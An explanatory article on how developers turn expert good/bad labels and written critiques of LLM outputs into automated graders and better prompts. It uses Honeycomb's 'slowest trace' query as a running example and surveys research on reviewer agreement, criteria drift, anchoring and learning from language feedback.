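# Using written human critiques and good/bad labels to build automated graders and improve prompts

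## Labels, critiques and the two uses made of them

Developers who build products on large language models often ask a subject expert to label a sample of the model's outputs good or bad and explain why in writing. They use these labels and critiques mainly to build an automated grader, a second language model that judges new outputs much as the expert would, and to improve the first model's prompt. Husain, who has helped more than 30 companies evaluate their systems, describes the practice in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*. Willison (2024), summarising the guide, notes that the labels give a team a score to optimise against and the critiques show what to improve.

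### The "slowest trace" record

The guide includes a real case from Honeycomb, whose software helps engineers see what their running systems are doing. Honeycomb released Query Assistant in May 2023, according to Majors and Carter's *Observability in the Age of AI*. An engineer types a request in ordinary English, and a language model turns it into a database query that runs on telemetry, the measurements that software sends out as it works.

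One request was "show me slowest trace". A trace is a log of the path a single request, such as a customer pressing "buy", takes through a software system, with a timing for each step. The model wrote a query that took the largest value in the duration column, sorted the results from longest to shortest, and kept one row. The query doesn't group by `trace.trace_id`, the column that identifies each measurement's trace, though it looks right at a glance.

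Suppose the database held three traces, whose longest steps took 120, 900 and 4,300 milliseconds. A query that groups by trace produces a row for each, sorts the rows, and keeps the one that names the third trace. The model's query pools all the measurements and returns the maximum duration over time, so the engineer learns that something took 4,300 milliseconds but not which trace to open. Honeycomb's *Observability, Meet Natural Language Querying with Query Assistant* advises users to ask for grouping by adding "by" and the name of a field, as in "slowest traces by endpoint". This user hadn't typed "by", so the model had to infer the grouping from the request.

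Phillip Carter, Honeycomb's expert on the query language, marked the query bad. He explained that the sorting was correct but the query "fails to group by trace.trace_id", so it could not show the slowest trace.

This case illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. Carter is the **reviewer**, the person (usually a domain expert) who judges the outputs. "Bad" is the **label**, the reviewer's verdict on one output, normally good/bad or pass/fail. His explanation is the **critique**, the written reasons for the label. The **record** consists of the request, the query, the label and the critique. Good outputs get critiques too. When a user asked for traces from a particular IP address, the model did group by trace, and Carter's critique explains that the query met the request without needless complexity.

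A developer who had only the label would know that the query was wrong, but not whether the fault lay in the column, the sort order, the row limit or something missing. The critique identifies the fault but may not show how much it matters. In Husain's example, an assistant cancels a flight without first asking the customer to confirm. The critic objects to this but still labels the response a pass, because the assistant did what the customer asked.

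A **prompt** is the text that tells a language model what to do. One prompt here tells Query Assistant's model how to write queries, and another instructs the **grader**, a language model that judges other models' outputs. Many research papers call a grader an LLM judge or LLM-as-a-judge. Honeycomb's grader reads a request and the resulting query, then writes its own critique and verdict. Some companies use "grader" more broadly. In OpenAI's *Getting started with datasets*, for instance, a grader can be any automated check, including a few lines of Python that test whether an answer has fewer than 50 words.

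A **rubric** is a written list of criteria that a grader or reviewer applies. Carter's critique concerns one query, but a developer could generalise it into a rubric item such as "a query that asks for individual traces groups its results by trace". Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces a ten-item rubric for answers to a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The items range from a hard rule that the answer contain exactly five distinct artefacts to broad principles about clear and engaging language.

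A **prompt optimiser** is a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. Given the "slowest trace" record, it might update Query Assistant's prompt with an instruction to group by `trace.trace_id` whenever a user asks for traces. **Feedback text** is any written comment on an output that the optimiser reads, whether it comes from a human, a model or a program. Both Carter's critique and an error message from a database that rejected a malformed query would count.

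### From the record to a grader, or to a better prompt

The first use of the record is to help build a grader. Husain put this one in the grader's prompt as a worked example, alongside others with their own labels and critiques. The prompt then gives a new request and query, and the grader has to produce a critique and a verdict in the same form. If the example works, the grader will mark the next query that leaves out the grouping as bad, even when the user's wording is different. The advantage is that a grader can check every query the product writes, while Carter has time to read only a few dozen.

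The usual way to check whether the grader can be trusted is to measure its **agreement** with the reviewer, which is how often their verdicts match on the same outputs. A fair test needs a **held-out set**, meaning records that the developer used only to test the grader, not to build it. If the grader's prompt includes the "slowest trace" record, it already contains the answer to that case, so a correct verdict there doesn't show that the grader can judge new cases.

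The second route uses critiques to improve the system under review directly, without a grader. A developer reads Carter's critique, adds an instruction about grouping to Query Assistant's prompt, and runs the request again. Husain recommends doing this first, fixing any obvious errors and reviewing again before building a grader. A lone developer who is also the expert and can read enough outputs in a few hours may not need a grader at first. Husain calls the grader a "hack" for getting people to look carefully at their data, and says most of the benefit comes from looking. His view is based on consulting experience across many projects, not a controlled comparison, but it is a useful reminder that reviewing data has value beyond building a grader.

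Carter's critique is useful for both graders and prompts because it identifies something missing. A developer can have a grader check for the grouping and add an instruction to the prompt to include it. Many critiques serve one purpose better than the other. For example, "This answer is confusing" may help a grader recognise confusing answers, but it gives a developer little to add to a prompt.

Both routes also pass on the reviewer's mistakes. A **blind spot** is a kind of defect that a reviewer consistently misses or does not count as a defect. Had Carter not cared about grouping, he would have marked the query good, the grader would have received a bad query labeled good, and nobody would have thought to change the prompt. Labels can also be inconsistent because of **criteria drift**, the change in a reviewer's standards as they review more outputs. The same fault can then get opposite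 labels in early and late records.

### Where the routes join

A finished grader can judge prompts as well as single outputs, and at that point the two routes meet. Say a developer has 200 past requests to Query Assistant, the current prompt, and a candidate prompt with the new line about grouping. The developer runs all 200 requests under each prompt and gives the 400 resulting queries to the grader. The score of a prompt *p* is the share of its outputs that the grader marks good:

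score(*p*) = (1/*n*) Σ *g*(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*)

Here *n* is the number of requests, *xᵢ* is one request, *yᵢ* is the query that the model writes for it under prompt *p*, and *g* is 1 if the grader's verdict is good and 0 if it is bad. If the current prompt gets 130 good verdicts out of 200 and the candidate gets 150, the scores are 65% and 75%, and the developer keeps the candidate without anyone having to read the 400 queries. A prompt optimiser can run the same comparison on dozens of candidates, which would be impractical if a person had to judge every output.

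The same critiques may now be used both to rewrite the prompt and to build the grader that tests whether the rewrite helped. This is convenient, but it makes the score a weak check on the reviewer. If Carter had been wrong about grouping, the new prompt would contain his mistake and the grader would score it well.

OpenAI built a set of tools around this arrangement. Its guide to datasets says that a good annotation gives the prompt optimiser context to work from and also helps to keep graders in line with what the developer wants. OpenAI's *Prompt optimizer* took in good/bad ratings, written critiques and grader results together, and needed as few as three annotated or graded rows to start. OpenAI's *Building resilient prompts using an evaluation flywheel* (2025) walks through the loop with an assistant that answers questions from people looking for an apartment:

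1. The developer reads around 50 failed outputs and writes a short note on each, such as "the link to the floorplan was broken".
2. The developer sorts the notes into groups, here scheduling faults and formatting faults.
3. The developer builds a grader for formatting, and another that compares the tour times on offer with the true ones.
4. The optimiser reads the outputs, the notes and the graders, and writes a new prompt.
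5. The same graders score the new prompt's outputs, and the developer annotates again where faults remain.

The walkthrough gives no scores from before and after, so it does not show how well the procedure works. OpenAI cautioned that the results depend on the quality of the graders, and that a rewritten prompt can do worse than the original on particular inputs. The first warning follows from the formula, because a fault that the grader overlooks does not lower a candidate's score. A rewrite that fixes the formatting but breaks something the grader misses can therefore still score higher. OpenAI has since made the evaluation platform read-only, set its shutdown for 30 November 2026, and pointed users to another product, Promptfoo, but the method does not depend on that platform.

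The grader's instructions are also a prompt, so an optimiser can revise them in the same way, using agreement with the human labels as the score. Husain usually adjusts grader prompts by hand and reports little success with optimisers.

### Preference training and the missing reason

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known way of training language models on human judgement, does not use written critiques. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give the classic account in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on answers that contractors had written. Contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned from these rankings to give each output a single score. In the usual formulation, the probability that a person prefers output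 A to output B is σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where *r* is the reward model's score and σ is a curve that turns any difference into a value between 0 and 1. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce higher-scoring outputs. People preferred the outputs of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the rankings used to train the reward model don't include people's reasons for their preferences.

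Collecting more detail does not necessarily help. Lambert describes an early interface at the AI company Anthropic that let workers add notes and rate their preference on an eight-point scale, which the reward model's training then reduced to a binary signal. In Honeycomb's case, RLHF would record only that Carter preferred a query with grouping to one without. The reward model would have to learn from many other pairs that the grouping, rather than, say, the length, made the difference. A preference also doesn't show whether either query was good enough to use, since the preferred one may only be less bad.

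In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) tried to include the reasons for judgments by training on written comments. They commented on a model's summaries of Reddit posts, had the model use each comment to write 20 revisions, and fine-tuned a model on the revision closest in meaning to each comment. With only 100 comments, evaluators preferred the new model's summaries to human ones 51% of the time, give or take five points. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) used up to 5,000 comments from hired annotators, and the advantage at 100 comments did not recur. With all 5,000, the model beat human summaries 31.3% of the time, though those human summaries were better than the Reddit users' own and so harder to beat. Using a reward model trained on plain comparisons to pick the best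 of 64 summaries worked better than training on comments alone, and combining the two methods worked best, at 50.8%.

Annotators also took longer to write a comment (about 182 seconds) than to make a comparison (about 61 seconds). And some of the improvement did not depend on the comments' content. Evaluators preferred a revision to the original 63.9% of the time when the model had a comment to work from, and 59.4% of the time when it had only an instruction to improve the summary. The early evidence therefore suggests that written reasons help, but less than one would expect from the argument about information.

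Interest has since revived. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) let a model attempt a task, read a critique and try again, then trained it to give the improved answer at the first attempt, without a critique. This beat a standard form of reinforcement learning on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trained its Composer 2.5 model partly with short written hints at the points where the model had gone wrong. Software supplied the comments in both cases, so neither result is much evidence about critiques from human reviewers. Some graders now give reasons again too. A **generative reward model** learns to write its reasons before its verdict, and developers use that verdict as the reward when they train another model.

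## How reviewers produce labels and critiques

Building a grader and improving a prompt both start with a person reading and judging outputs. Husain calls his procedure for this "critique shadowing". It is simple enough for an ordinary product team to follow, though other practitioners and researchers dispute several of his choices.

### Critique shadowing, step by step

The team first picks a "principal domain expert", the person whose judgement matters most to the product's success. For a tool that analyses contracts this would be a lawyer, and for a support chatbot perhaps the director of customer service. Developers often do the reviewing themselves or hand it to their boss, which Husain considers a recipe for disaster. In a small company the founder may be the right person, but the team should check the founder's assumptions against user feedback.

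Next the team collects cases. Most logged requests are routine, so Husain varies the cases by the product feature in use, the situation it has to handle, and the kind of user. For a shop's assistant, one combination might be order tracking, an invalid order number and a new customer. If no real conversation fits, a language model can write the customer's message, but the reply has to come from the actual product. In hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, Husain and the researcher Shreya Shankar caution that invented messages can't show how common a fault is in real use. They also recommend including some random cases in every batch, because software that picks cases that look faulty favours the faults it can already detect.

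The reviewer needs everything relevant to a case on one screen. In one of Husain's examples, a new customer asks about order "ABC123", and the assistant replies that it can't find the order and asks the customer to check the number. The reply looks acceptable until the reviewer sees that the database lookup had returned the correct format for order numbers, which the assistant could have passed on but didn't. A spreadsheet is sometimes enough for this, but Husain usually recommends building a small web page.

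The reviewer gives a pass or a fail based only on whether the AI achieved the desired outcome, then explains the judgment in enough detail for a new employee to understand. The reviewer doesn't need to work out why the software failed yet. On hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar also want reviewers to note problems that aren't the model's fault, such as a missing tracking link in a product that has no way to fetch one.

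Husain starts with about 30 examples and continues until he sees no new kinds of failure. The newer advice on hamel.dev is to review at least 100 varied cases. If a fault affects one output in 50, a random sample of 30 will miss it about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰), and a sample of 100 about 13% of the time. A reviewer who stops seeing new kinds of failure has therefore probably found the common ones but may have missed rare ones.

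### Pass/fail or a scale

Having to choose between good and bad makes the expert work out what the product has to do. On a scale from 1 to 5, reviewers can avoid a hard decision by choosing the middle. Many teams prefer the scale because it seems to record more, but Husain objects that nobody can say what separates a 3 from a 4, or what to do about a 3.

Other teams have had the same trouble with fine scales. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers of a family of language models defined each of five levels of quality. For some criteria, the levels were so similar that even experts struggled to apply them accurately, so the developers used two levels for those and kept five for others. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), experts rated long answers to clinical questions, and the researchers found that the "partially agree" options added variability but nothing useful. They merged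 the partial ratings with the full ones and kept "neutral", which left three levels. Both cases support coarse scales, but not two-point scales specifically.

In standard statistics, pass/fail labels usually need larger samples than scales to detect a difference. If scores follow a bell curve and reviewers use the scale reliably, splitting the scores into two halves discards information, and a team needs about 1.6 times as many cases to detect a small improvement. On hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar argue for pass/fail on the grounds that scales need the larger samples. Their argument depends on reviewers using scales unreliably, which seems likely for a vague quality such as "helpfulness" and less likely for something reviewers can count.

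Pass/fail labels also don't show how bad a failure is. A practitioner interviewed for *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2024) complained that some criteria can tolerate failures while others "must absolutely pass". Husain uses the critique to record severity, and in his flight-cancellation example it notes a serious flaw in an output that passes. A team can also split a criterion into several pass/fail checks. Instead of rating accuracy from 1 to 5, it can check for each of five expected facts and report that the answer contained four. Neither Husain nor the Salamandra and *CQA-Eval* teams built graders from both kinds of label and compared them, so the effect of this choice on the finished grader is still unknown.

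### One expert or several

Husain prefers a single expert because the labels then follow one standard and nobody has to settle disputes. He and Shankar call this person a "benevolent dictator" and suggest on hamel.dev that a product may be too broad if it needs five experts to judge one interaction. They make an exception for large organisations that work across several fields or cultures.

Google's web-developer team warns in Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* that a grader based on one expert's judgments takes on that person's biases. The team explains that adding a second expert lets a developer spot disagreements, and adding a third lets a majority settle them. Before anyone votes, the experts should label the same cases independently and compare their reasons. If one designer takes "playful" to mean creative language and another bright colours, the rubric needs a clearer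 definition.

A better rubric won't settle every disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 model responses to invented mental health messages. They had similar training and shared a calibrated rubric with eight factors. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong label could do the most damage. On one factor they agreed less than chance would predict.

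Some raters were consistently harsher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Differences in strictness alone could produce that gap, so the interviews are better evidence that the raters disagreed about what good care is. Each psychiatrist had a coherent view of it, but one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to cultural context. The study shows that experts can disagree in this way, but three raters are too few to show how common such disagreement is.

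Averaging hides such a disagreement. If one psychiatrist gives a response 5 and another gives it 1, the average is 3, a score neither thinks is right. Majority voting among three reviewers has a similar problem. A different pair may agree on each case, so the final labels might not follow any one reviewer's standard. Critiques are even harder to combine because the team can't average two explanations. It either discards the losing side's reasons or gives the grader contradictory examples.

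Choosing one expert avoids mixing competing views by adopting one of them. Husain's first example of a principal domain expert is a psychologist for a mental health assistant, and Jafari and colleagues' results suggest that in this field, what counts as good may depend largely on which expert is chosen. A company may still have to choose one, but it can at least have a second expert critique some of the same cases first, so that it knows which view it is rejecting.

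### Criteria that change during grading

Even a single reviewer doesn't start with a fixed standard. Shankar and colleagues saw this when they tested EvalGen, a program that helps developers build automatic checks. EvalGen has a language model suggest criteria and write several checks for each, as either Python code or prompts for a grader. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen then keeps the check that best matches those marks.

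Shankar and colleagues recruited nine people who had built products on language models and watched them use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The supplied task was to extract up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and describe each name in a sentence, without treating hashtags as names. The participants needed criteria to grade, but they discovered many of their criteria by grading. The researchers called this criteria drift.

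Five of the nine participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two people at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after reading more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Another noticed that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike", and said of deciding whether the rule against hashtags covered that, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

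One participant twice marked an output bad to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad. Those labels don't record what the participant thought. If the participant also had to write a critique, it would either give a reason they no longer believed or show that they disagreed with the label.

The participants had under an hour, and most worked on a task that wasn't their own, so some of the drift may have come from getting used to the material. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would end it. The criteria changed in response to the outputs, so a new model or prompt could change them again. They compare grading to the way courts keep refining a legal standard as new cases arrive. Even Carter, who was working with familiar material at Honeycomb, told Husain after reading a grader's critiques that he had been judging some edge cases inconsistently.

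In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) ask whether some of this apparent learning is overfitting, in which reviewers fit their standards too closely to the outputs in front of them. They asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay users to write criteria for three tasks in their field, first from the request alone and then after reading three model outputs. Five language models did the same.

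The experts wrote detailed criteria before they saw any output. One dietitian, for example, set limits on the added sugar in a recommended breakfast cereal. After the experts read the outputs, their criteria focused more on presentation. The dietitians at first wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, but after reading the outputs they wrote an average of 4.2 each. The criteria from experts, lay users and models also became more alike, because all three groups wrote about features of those outputs, such as bulleted lists.

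Some late criteria were clearly useful. One dietitian ruled out carb cycling and the paleo diet after reading an output that recommended them. That rule would apply to any weight-loss answer the dietitian judged, from any model. But a criterion requiring a bulleted list of foods under the recommendations may only reflect one output that contained such a list. A team could test a late criterion by applying it to outputs from a different model, but Szymanski and colleagues didn't test whether either set of criteria led to better grading.

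Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any outputs, and review outputs afterwards if there is time. The Chrome team also wants the rubric first. Husain and Shankar advise against starting with a detailed rubric, because reviewers who are ticking off items may overlook problems that aren't on the list. Szymanski and colleagues point out that teachers write rubrics before marking, while Shankar and colleagues point out that teachers revise them as they mark. A team can combine the two approaches by having the expert list the essential requirements from the request alone and then write free-form notes on the outputs. Recording which criteria were added later lets the team go back and question them.

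### Checking and repairing the labels

A reviewer's verdicts can also vary when the criteria haven't changed. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers at Duke University rated seven research ideas from 0 to 10, then rated a second set of seven, typically about three weeks later. One idea appeared in both sets, and the researchers didn't know it would. Their two ratings of it had a reliability of only 0.59. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points, which could easily be chance, so most of the change came from individuals moving up or down rather than everyone growing more lenient. The weight the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility stayed about the same.

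This instability can make a system seem to have improved. Zhang and colleagues tuned an automated evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second. The apparent gain disappeared once they corrected for how much each person's rating of the repeated idea had changed. The correction is rough because it depends on one idea per person.

A team with one expert can run a small version of the same test. Chrome for Developers suggests that the expert relabel a random 10% of the cases a week later without seeing the earlier labels. It also suggests labelling only 30 to 50 cases, so 10% is three to five. If the expert would reverse one verdict in ten, five relabelled cases would show no reversals 59% of the time, and twenty would show none 12% of the time. With a small set, it makes sense to relabel much more than a tenth.

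Another check is to have a second expert label a subset. *Autorubric* (2026) gives an example in which 50 of 100 test items were labeled a second time, without access to the first labels. Chance-corrected agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.87 on how natural a response sounded, 0.62 on factual accuracy, and 0.51 on whether the length was right. The disputes about factual accuracy were mostly over whether an omission counted as an error. Scoring agreement separately for each criterion shows a team which definitions to fix. The first labels were made when the test items were written, so these figures measure how stable those labels are more than how well two reviewers agree. None of these checks will find a defect that both reviewers overlook.

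When the criteria change, Husain and Shankar advise relabelling the affected examples, which the critiques can help the team find. If a reviewer decides that one common noun in a list of names is acceptable after all, the team can search the failed records for critiques about common nouns and reconsider those labels. The search is much less useful if the reviewer becomes stricter. The affected records are then mostly passes, and their critiques may not mention a feature that nobody minded at the time, so someone has to read the passes again.

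### Starting from a model's draft

A language model can save the expert time by drafting labels and critiques for the expert to correct. Chrome for Developers recommends this and says that checking a judgement is faster than writing one. On hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar want the reviewer to annotate at least the first 30 cases without a model's help, because early suggestions can bias their judgement. After that, a model can look for similar faults, and the reviewer can accept or reject each suggestion.

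They are worried about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured it with 410 crowdworkers, who assigned themes to quotes from community conversations. For the main set of 200 quotes, about health and vaccination in New York, some workers saw labels suggested by GPT-4 and others saw none. Five people labelled each quote, and the researchers kept the labels that at least three had chosen.

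Without suggestions, the overlap between the workers' labels and GPT-4's was 40%. With suggestions, it was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them, and telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI didn't prevent the effect. Workers assigned the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes without suggestions and 19 with them. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident but took longer, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 without suggestions, although they also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions.

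The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much better than it was. Schroeder and colleagues compared its labels with the workers' using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missed labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided workers and 0.79 against workers who had seen its suggestions. A team that drafts labels with a model and then tests a grader based on the same model risks overstating the grader's performance in the same way. A second reviewer won't necessarily reveal the problem, because two people who start from the same draft will also agree more with each other. When the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance, the overlap between GPT-4's labels and those all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38%.

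The experiment used crowdworkers and older models, and the workers chose labels rather than editing critiques. An expert may be quicker to reject a bad suggestion, but a draft critique includes an argument, which could make a wrong verdict more persuasive. Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether the findings hold for experts.

A safer way to use the model is to show its answer only after the reviewer has given their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did this when labelling what a text reveals about its speaker. The model caught things that people had missed, such as an Italian remark that some food "doesn't look vegetarian", which suggests that the speaker is vegetarian. On a set of cases chosen largely for disagreement, the original annotators had often found only about half of the labels in the final version. The people who decided the final labels had seen the model's answers, so the comparison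 may make the model look slightly better than it is.

At Honeycomb, Husain sent Carter a spreadsheet that already contained the model's critique and verdict for each query, and Carter added his own. Carter therefore seems to have read the model's judgments before making his, which is the riskier order. The model's reasoning helped him notice his inconsistencies, but it may also have made him more likely to agree with the model, which could explain some of the agreement Husain then measured.

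## What a critique must say to be useful

Critiques take longer to write than labels, so they are worth writing only if they give a developer or grader information that labels don't.

### Why a reason can teach more than a verdict

Suppose a developer wants to find the rule that a reviewer uses to fail outputs, and has 1,024 equally likely candidate rules. Identifying the rule takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss.

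If 10% of outputs fail, a label carries on average at most

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

A fail gives the developer 3.3 bits of information, but nine labels in ten are passes, and a pass gives only 0.15 bits because the developer expected it. The average label therefore gives about 0.47 bits. Picking one rule out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, so the developer should expect to need at least 22 labels (10 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 21.3). Elimination gives the same answer. If each rule fails a different tenth of the outputs, a fail rules out nine in ten of the remaining candidates and a pass rules out one in ten. On average, 22 labels include about two fails, which cut the list from 1,024 to about ten, and twenty passes, which cut it to about one. One correct critique that names the rule narrows the list just as far.

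The figure of 22 labels is close to the best case, because it assumes that the reviewer is perfectly consistent and that every new output helps to separate the remaining rules. Real candidate rules overlap. For example, the "slowest trace" query breaks both "a query that asks for a trace must group by trace" and "a query that takes a maximum must group by something", so more queries like it won't show which rule Carter had in mind. A developer who picks outputs with an even chance of failing gets up to one bit per label and could finish in ten labels.

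A critique that picks one rule from 1,024 equally likely candidates provides 10 bits, but only if the true rule is among them, the reviewer describes it correctly, and the reader understands it as the reviewer meant it. In practice, the candidates are rarely equally likely. Naming a rule the reader already thought 50% likely provides one bit, while naming one the reader gave a one-in-a-million chance provides about 20. Telling a grader that answers should be accurate teaches it very little, because that rule was already very likely.

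Misreading is a practical problem because reviewers usually comment on one output and leave the reader to infer the general rule. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) presents TRACE, a method that tests each rule extracted from feedback before relying on it. On a recommendation task, a version of TRACE succeeded 73% of the time within 20 attempts, compared with at most 42% for the prompting methods in the comparison. It also handled corrupted rules better than a method that simply accumulated rules, provided it could still reliably detect false ones. A developer can likewise test a rule on other records before adding it to the rubric.

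### The formal version of the argument

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, study an agent that attempts a task, receives a comment and tries again. Each attempt has a score, but the agent never sees it. The theory makes three assumptions:

1. The agent's set of hypotheses about the task includes the true one, and the agent can work out how any attempt would score under each hypothesis.
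2. The agent can check whether a comment is consistent with a hypothesis.
3. The comments are unbiased, meaning that on average the true hypothesis fits them at least as well as any other.

Xu and colleagues measure a task's difficulty by its "transfer eluder dimension", which is roughly the longest series of attempts in which the comments so far still leave the next attempt's score uncertain. In their main example, the agent has to find a hidden sequence of *L* reasoning steps, with *S* options for each. The last column below shows the case of five steps and ten options, ignoring constant factors.

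| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows with | Five steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all the steps are right | *S*ᴸ | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | *S* × *L* | 50 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | *L* | 5 |
| The whole correct sequence | constant | 1 |

The main theorem is about HELiX, an algorithm that discards hypotheses that don't fit the comments. Ignoring logarithmic terms and a factor for the size of the hypothesis set, its total shortfall from the best possible score over *T* attempts grows no faster than *T*^(3/4) × √*d*, where *d* is the difficulty. That is slower than *T*, so the average shortfall per attempt shrinks towards zero. Xu and colleagues also prove that if the comments distinguish between hypotheses at least as well as scores would, *d* is no larger than the equivalent measure for learning from scores.

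If the comments are random text, *d* is infinite and the theory guarantees nothing. But a task can be easy even when *d* is infinite, if a comment reveals the best answer. The theory also describes repeated attempts at one problem, whereas a grader has to apply what it learns to new requests. For critiques, the theory matters because locating a fault greatly reduces search, and giving the correction reduces it further.

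### The parts of the "slowest trace" critique

Carter's critique of the "slowest trace" query is only 37 words long, but it contains five useful parts, some of them implied.

| Part | Carter's critique |
|---|---|
| Place of the defect | The query's grouping, which is missing |
| Criterion broken | A request for a trace needs results grouped by trace |
| Evidence | The query takes the maximum duration and sorts it, but has no `trace.trace_id` grouping |
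| Consequence | The user sees the largest duration over time and can't tell which trace was slowest |
| What a correct output would do | Group by `trace.trace_id` |

A developer can edit the prompt using just the place and the correction, but a grader needs the criterion and the evidence to recognise the same fault in a different query. Stating the consequence helps the grader handle exceptions. For example, if another query identified the slowest trace without grouping, a grader that had been told why grouping mattered could still pass it.

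*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that models pick up the criterion from a critique. The researchers gave a model annotators' one- or two-sentence reasons for preferring one answer to another, then looked at which criteria it was inclined to name. After reading that an answer was "difficult to read", for example, it strongly favoured "readability". Where the reason made the model more certain, its top choice had an average similarity of 0.713 to the annotator's criteria, compared with 0.647 when the reason came from another example. The gap is modest, and the test did not measure whether the model's verdicts were accurate.

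Carter's critique leaves out three things that would help with harder cases. Carter doesn't say how severe the fault is, so a grader can't tell whether a missing grouping would outweigh the strengths of an otherwise excellent query. The critique credits the sorting but doesn't explain why any other flaws had no effect on the verdict. It also doesn't specify when the rule applies. A user who asks for the average duration of all traces wants one number, so grouping by trace would be wrong.

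A version with all eight parts might read:

> The user asked for a trace, but the query doesn't group by `trace.trace_id`, so it returns the largest duration without identifying the trace it belongs to. This fault alone fails the query, because the user can't open the trace they asked for. The query should add that grouping and keep the sorting. The one-row limit is fine here. Results must identify traces when users ask for particular ones, but not when they ask for an overall figure such as an average.

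Few reviewers will write this much for every output, and an obvious failure doesn't need it. The last three parts are most useful when an output has several flaws or the reviewer hesitated over the label.

### Four ways a critique can fail

**A critique can be too terse.** If Carter had written only "no grouping", a colleague at Honeycomb would probably have understood. But a grader couldn't determine from those words which column was missing or whether every query needs grouping, and it might wrongly fail an ungrouped query for the total number of errors. Husain lists both very terse critiques and missing critiques as common mistakes in grader prompts.

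**A critique can be too generic to be useful.** "The query doesn't fully meet the user's needs and could be more accurate" fits almost any bad query. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) includes instructions for scoring the reasons graders give when they compare two answers. A reason gets credit if it identifies a specific, substantive weakness in the rejected answer or a real advantage of the chosen one. It gets none if it only calls an answer "better" or "more complete", or mentions only surface properties such as formatting. Excluding formatting would be wrong for a product where it matters. For a single output, a reviewer can ask whether the critique would fit a different bad output equally well.

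A critique can depend on information the grader doesn't have. For example, "this customer keeps its trace IDs in a different column, so the grouping is wrong" may be correct, but a grader that sees only the request and the query would learn to reject good grouping. Husain advises that the examples include the same information the reviewer used, such as details about the user or the system. The grader then needs that information for every new case too. If the team can't supply it, the record doesn't belong in the grader's prompt.

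**A critique can contradict its label.** For example, a reviewer might label a query "bad" but write "the query uses the right column, sorts it correctly and returns one row". The reviewer may have clicked the wrong button, or noticed the missing grouping and forgotten to mention it. Either way, the grader gets only the query's strengths as an explanation for the "bad" label.

A team can catch such mismatches by hiding the labels and asking a colleague to guess them from the critiques. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of the reasons people wrote for preferring one answer to another. Readers who saw neither the question nor the answers correctly identified the original preference from 99% of 75 human reasons. An automatic check of the preference implied by the text was right 81–88% of the time in six languages but only 56% in Yoruba. The human reasons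 averaged about 30 words, so a critique doesn't need to be long to make its verdict clear.

This test can't show whether the verdict was right, because a coherent argument can also support a wrong label. When model graders in the same study disagreed with the human preference, readers could still recover the graders' verdicts from 87% of their reasons.

### Testing Husain's own examples

Husain's guide includes a table of example critiques for an imaginary assistant. The critic passes the flight-cancellation response but calls its missing confirmation a "critical oversight". In another row, a customer wants help with a billing statement, and the assistant asks for an account number and full name. The critic uses the same phrase for the assistant's failure to verify the customer's identity securely, but fails the response.

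A grader given both examples must infer why one critical oversight is acceptable and the other isn't. Husain's basic question, whether the AI achieved the desired outcome, may explain the difference, since the first assistant finished the task and the second had barely started. But it doesn't explain every verdict in the table. When a user can't log in and the assistant directs them to "Forgot Password", the critic fails the reply as generic and unsympathetic, even though it might have solved the problem. When the assistant correctly names the capital of France, the critic wishes for more engagement but passes the answer.

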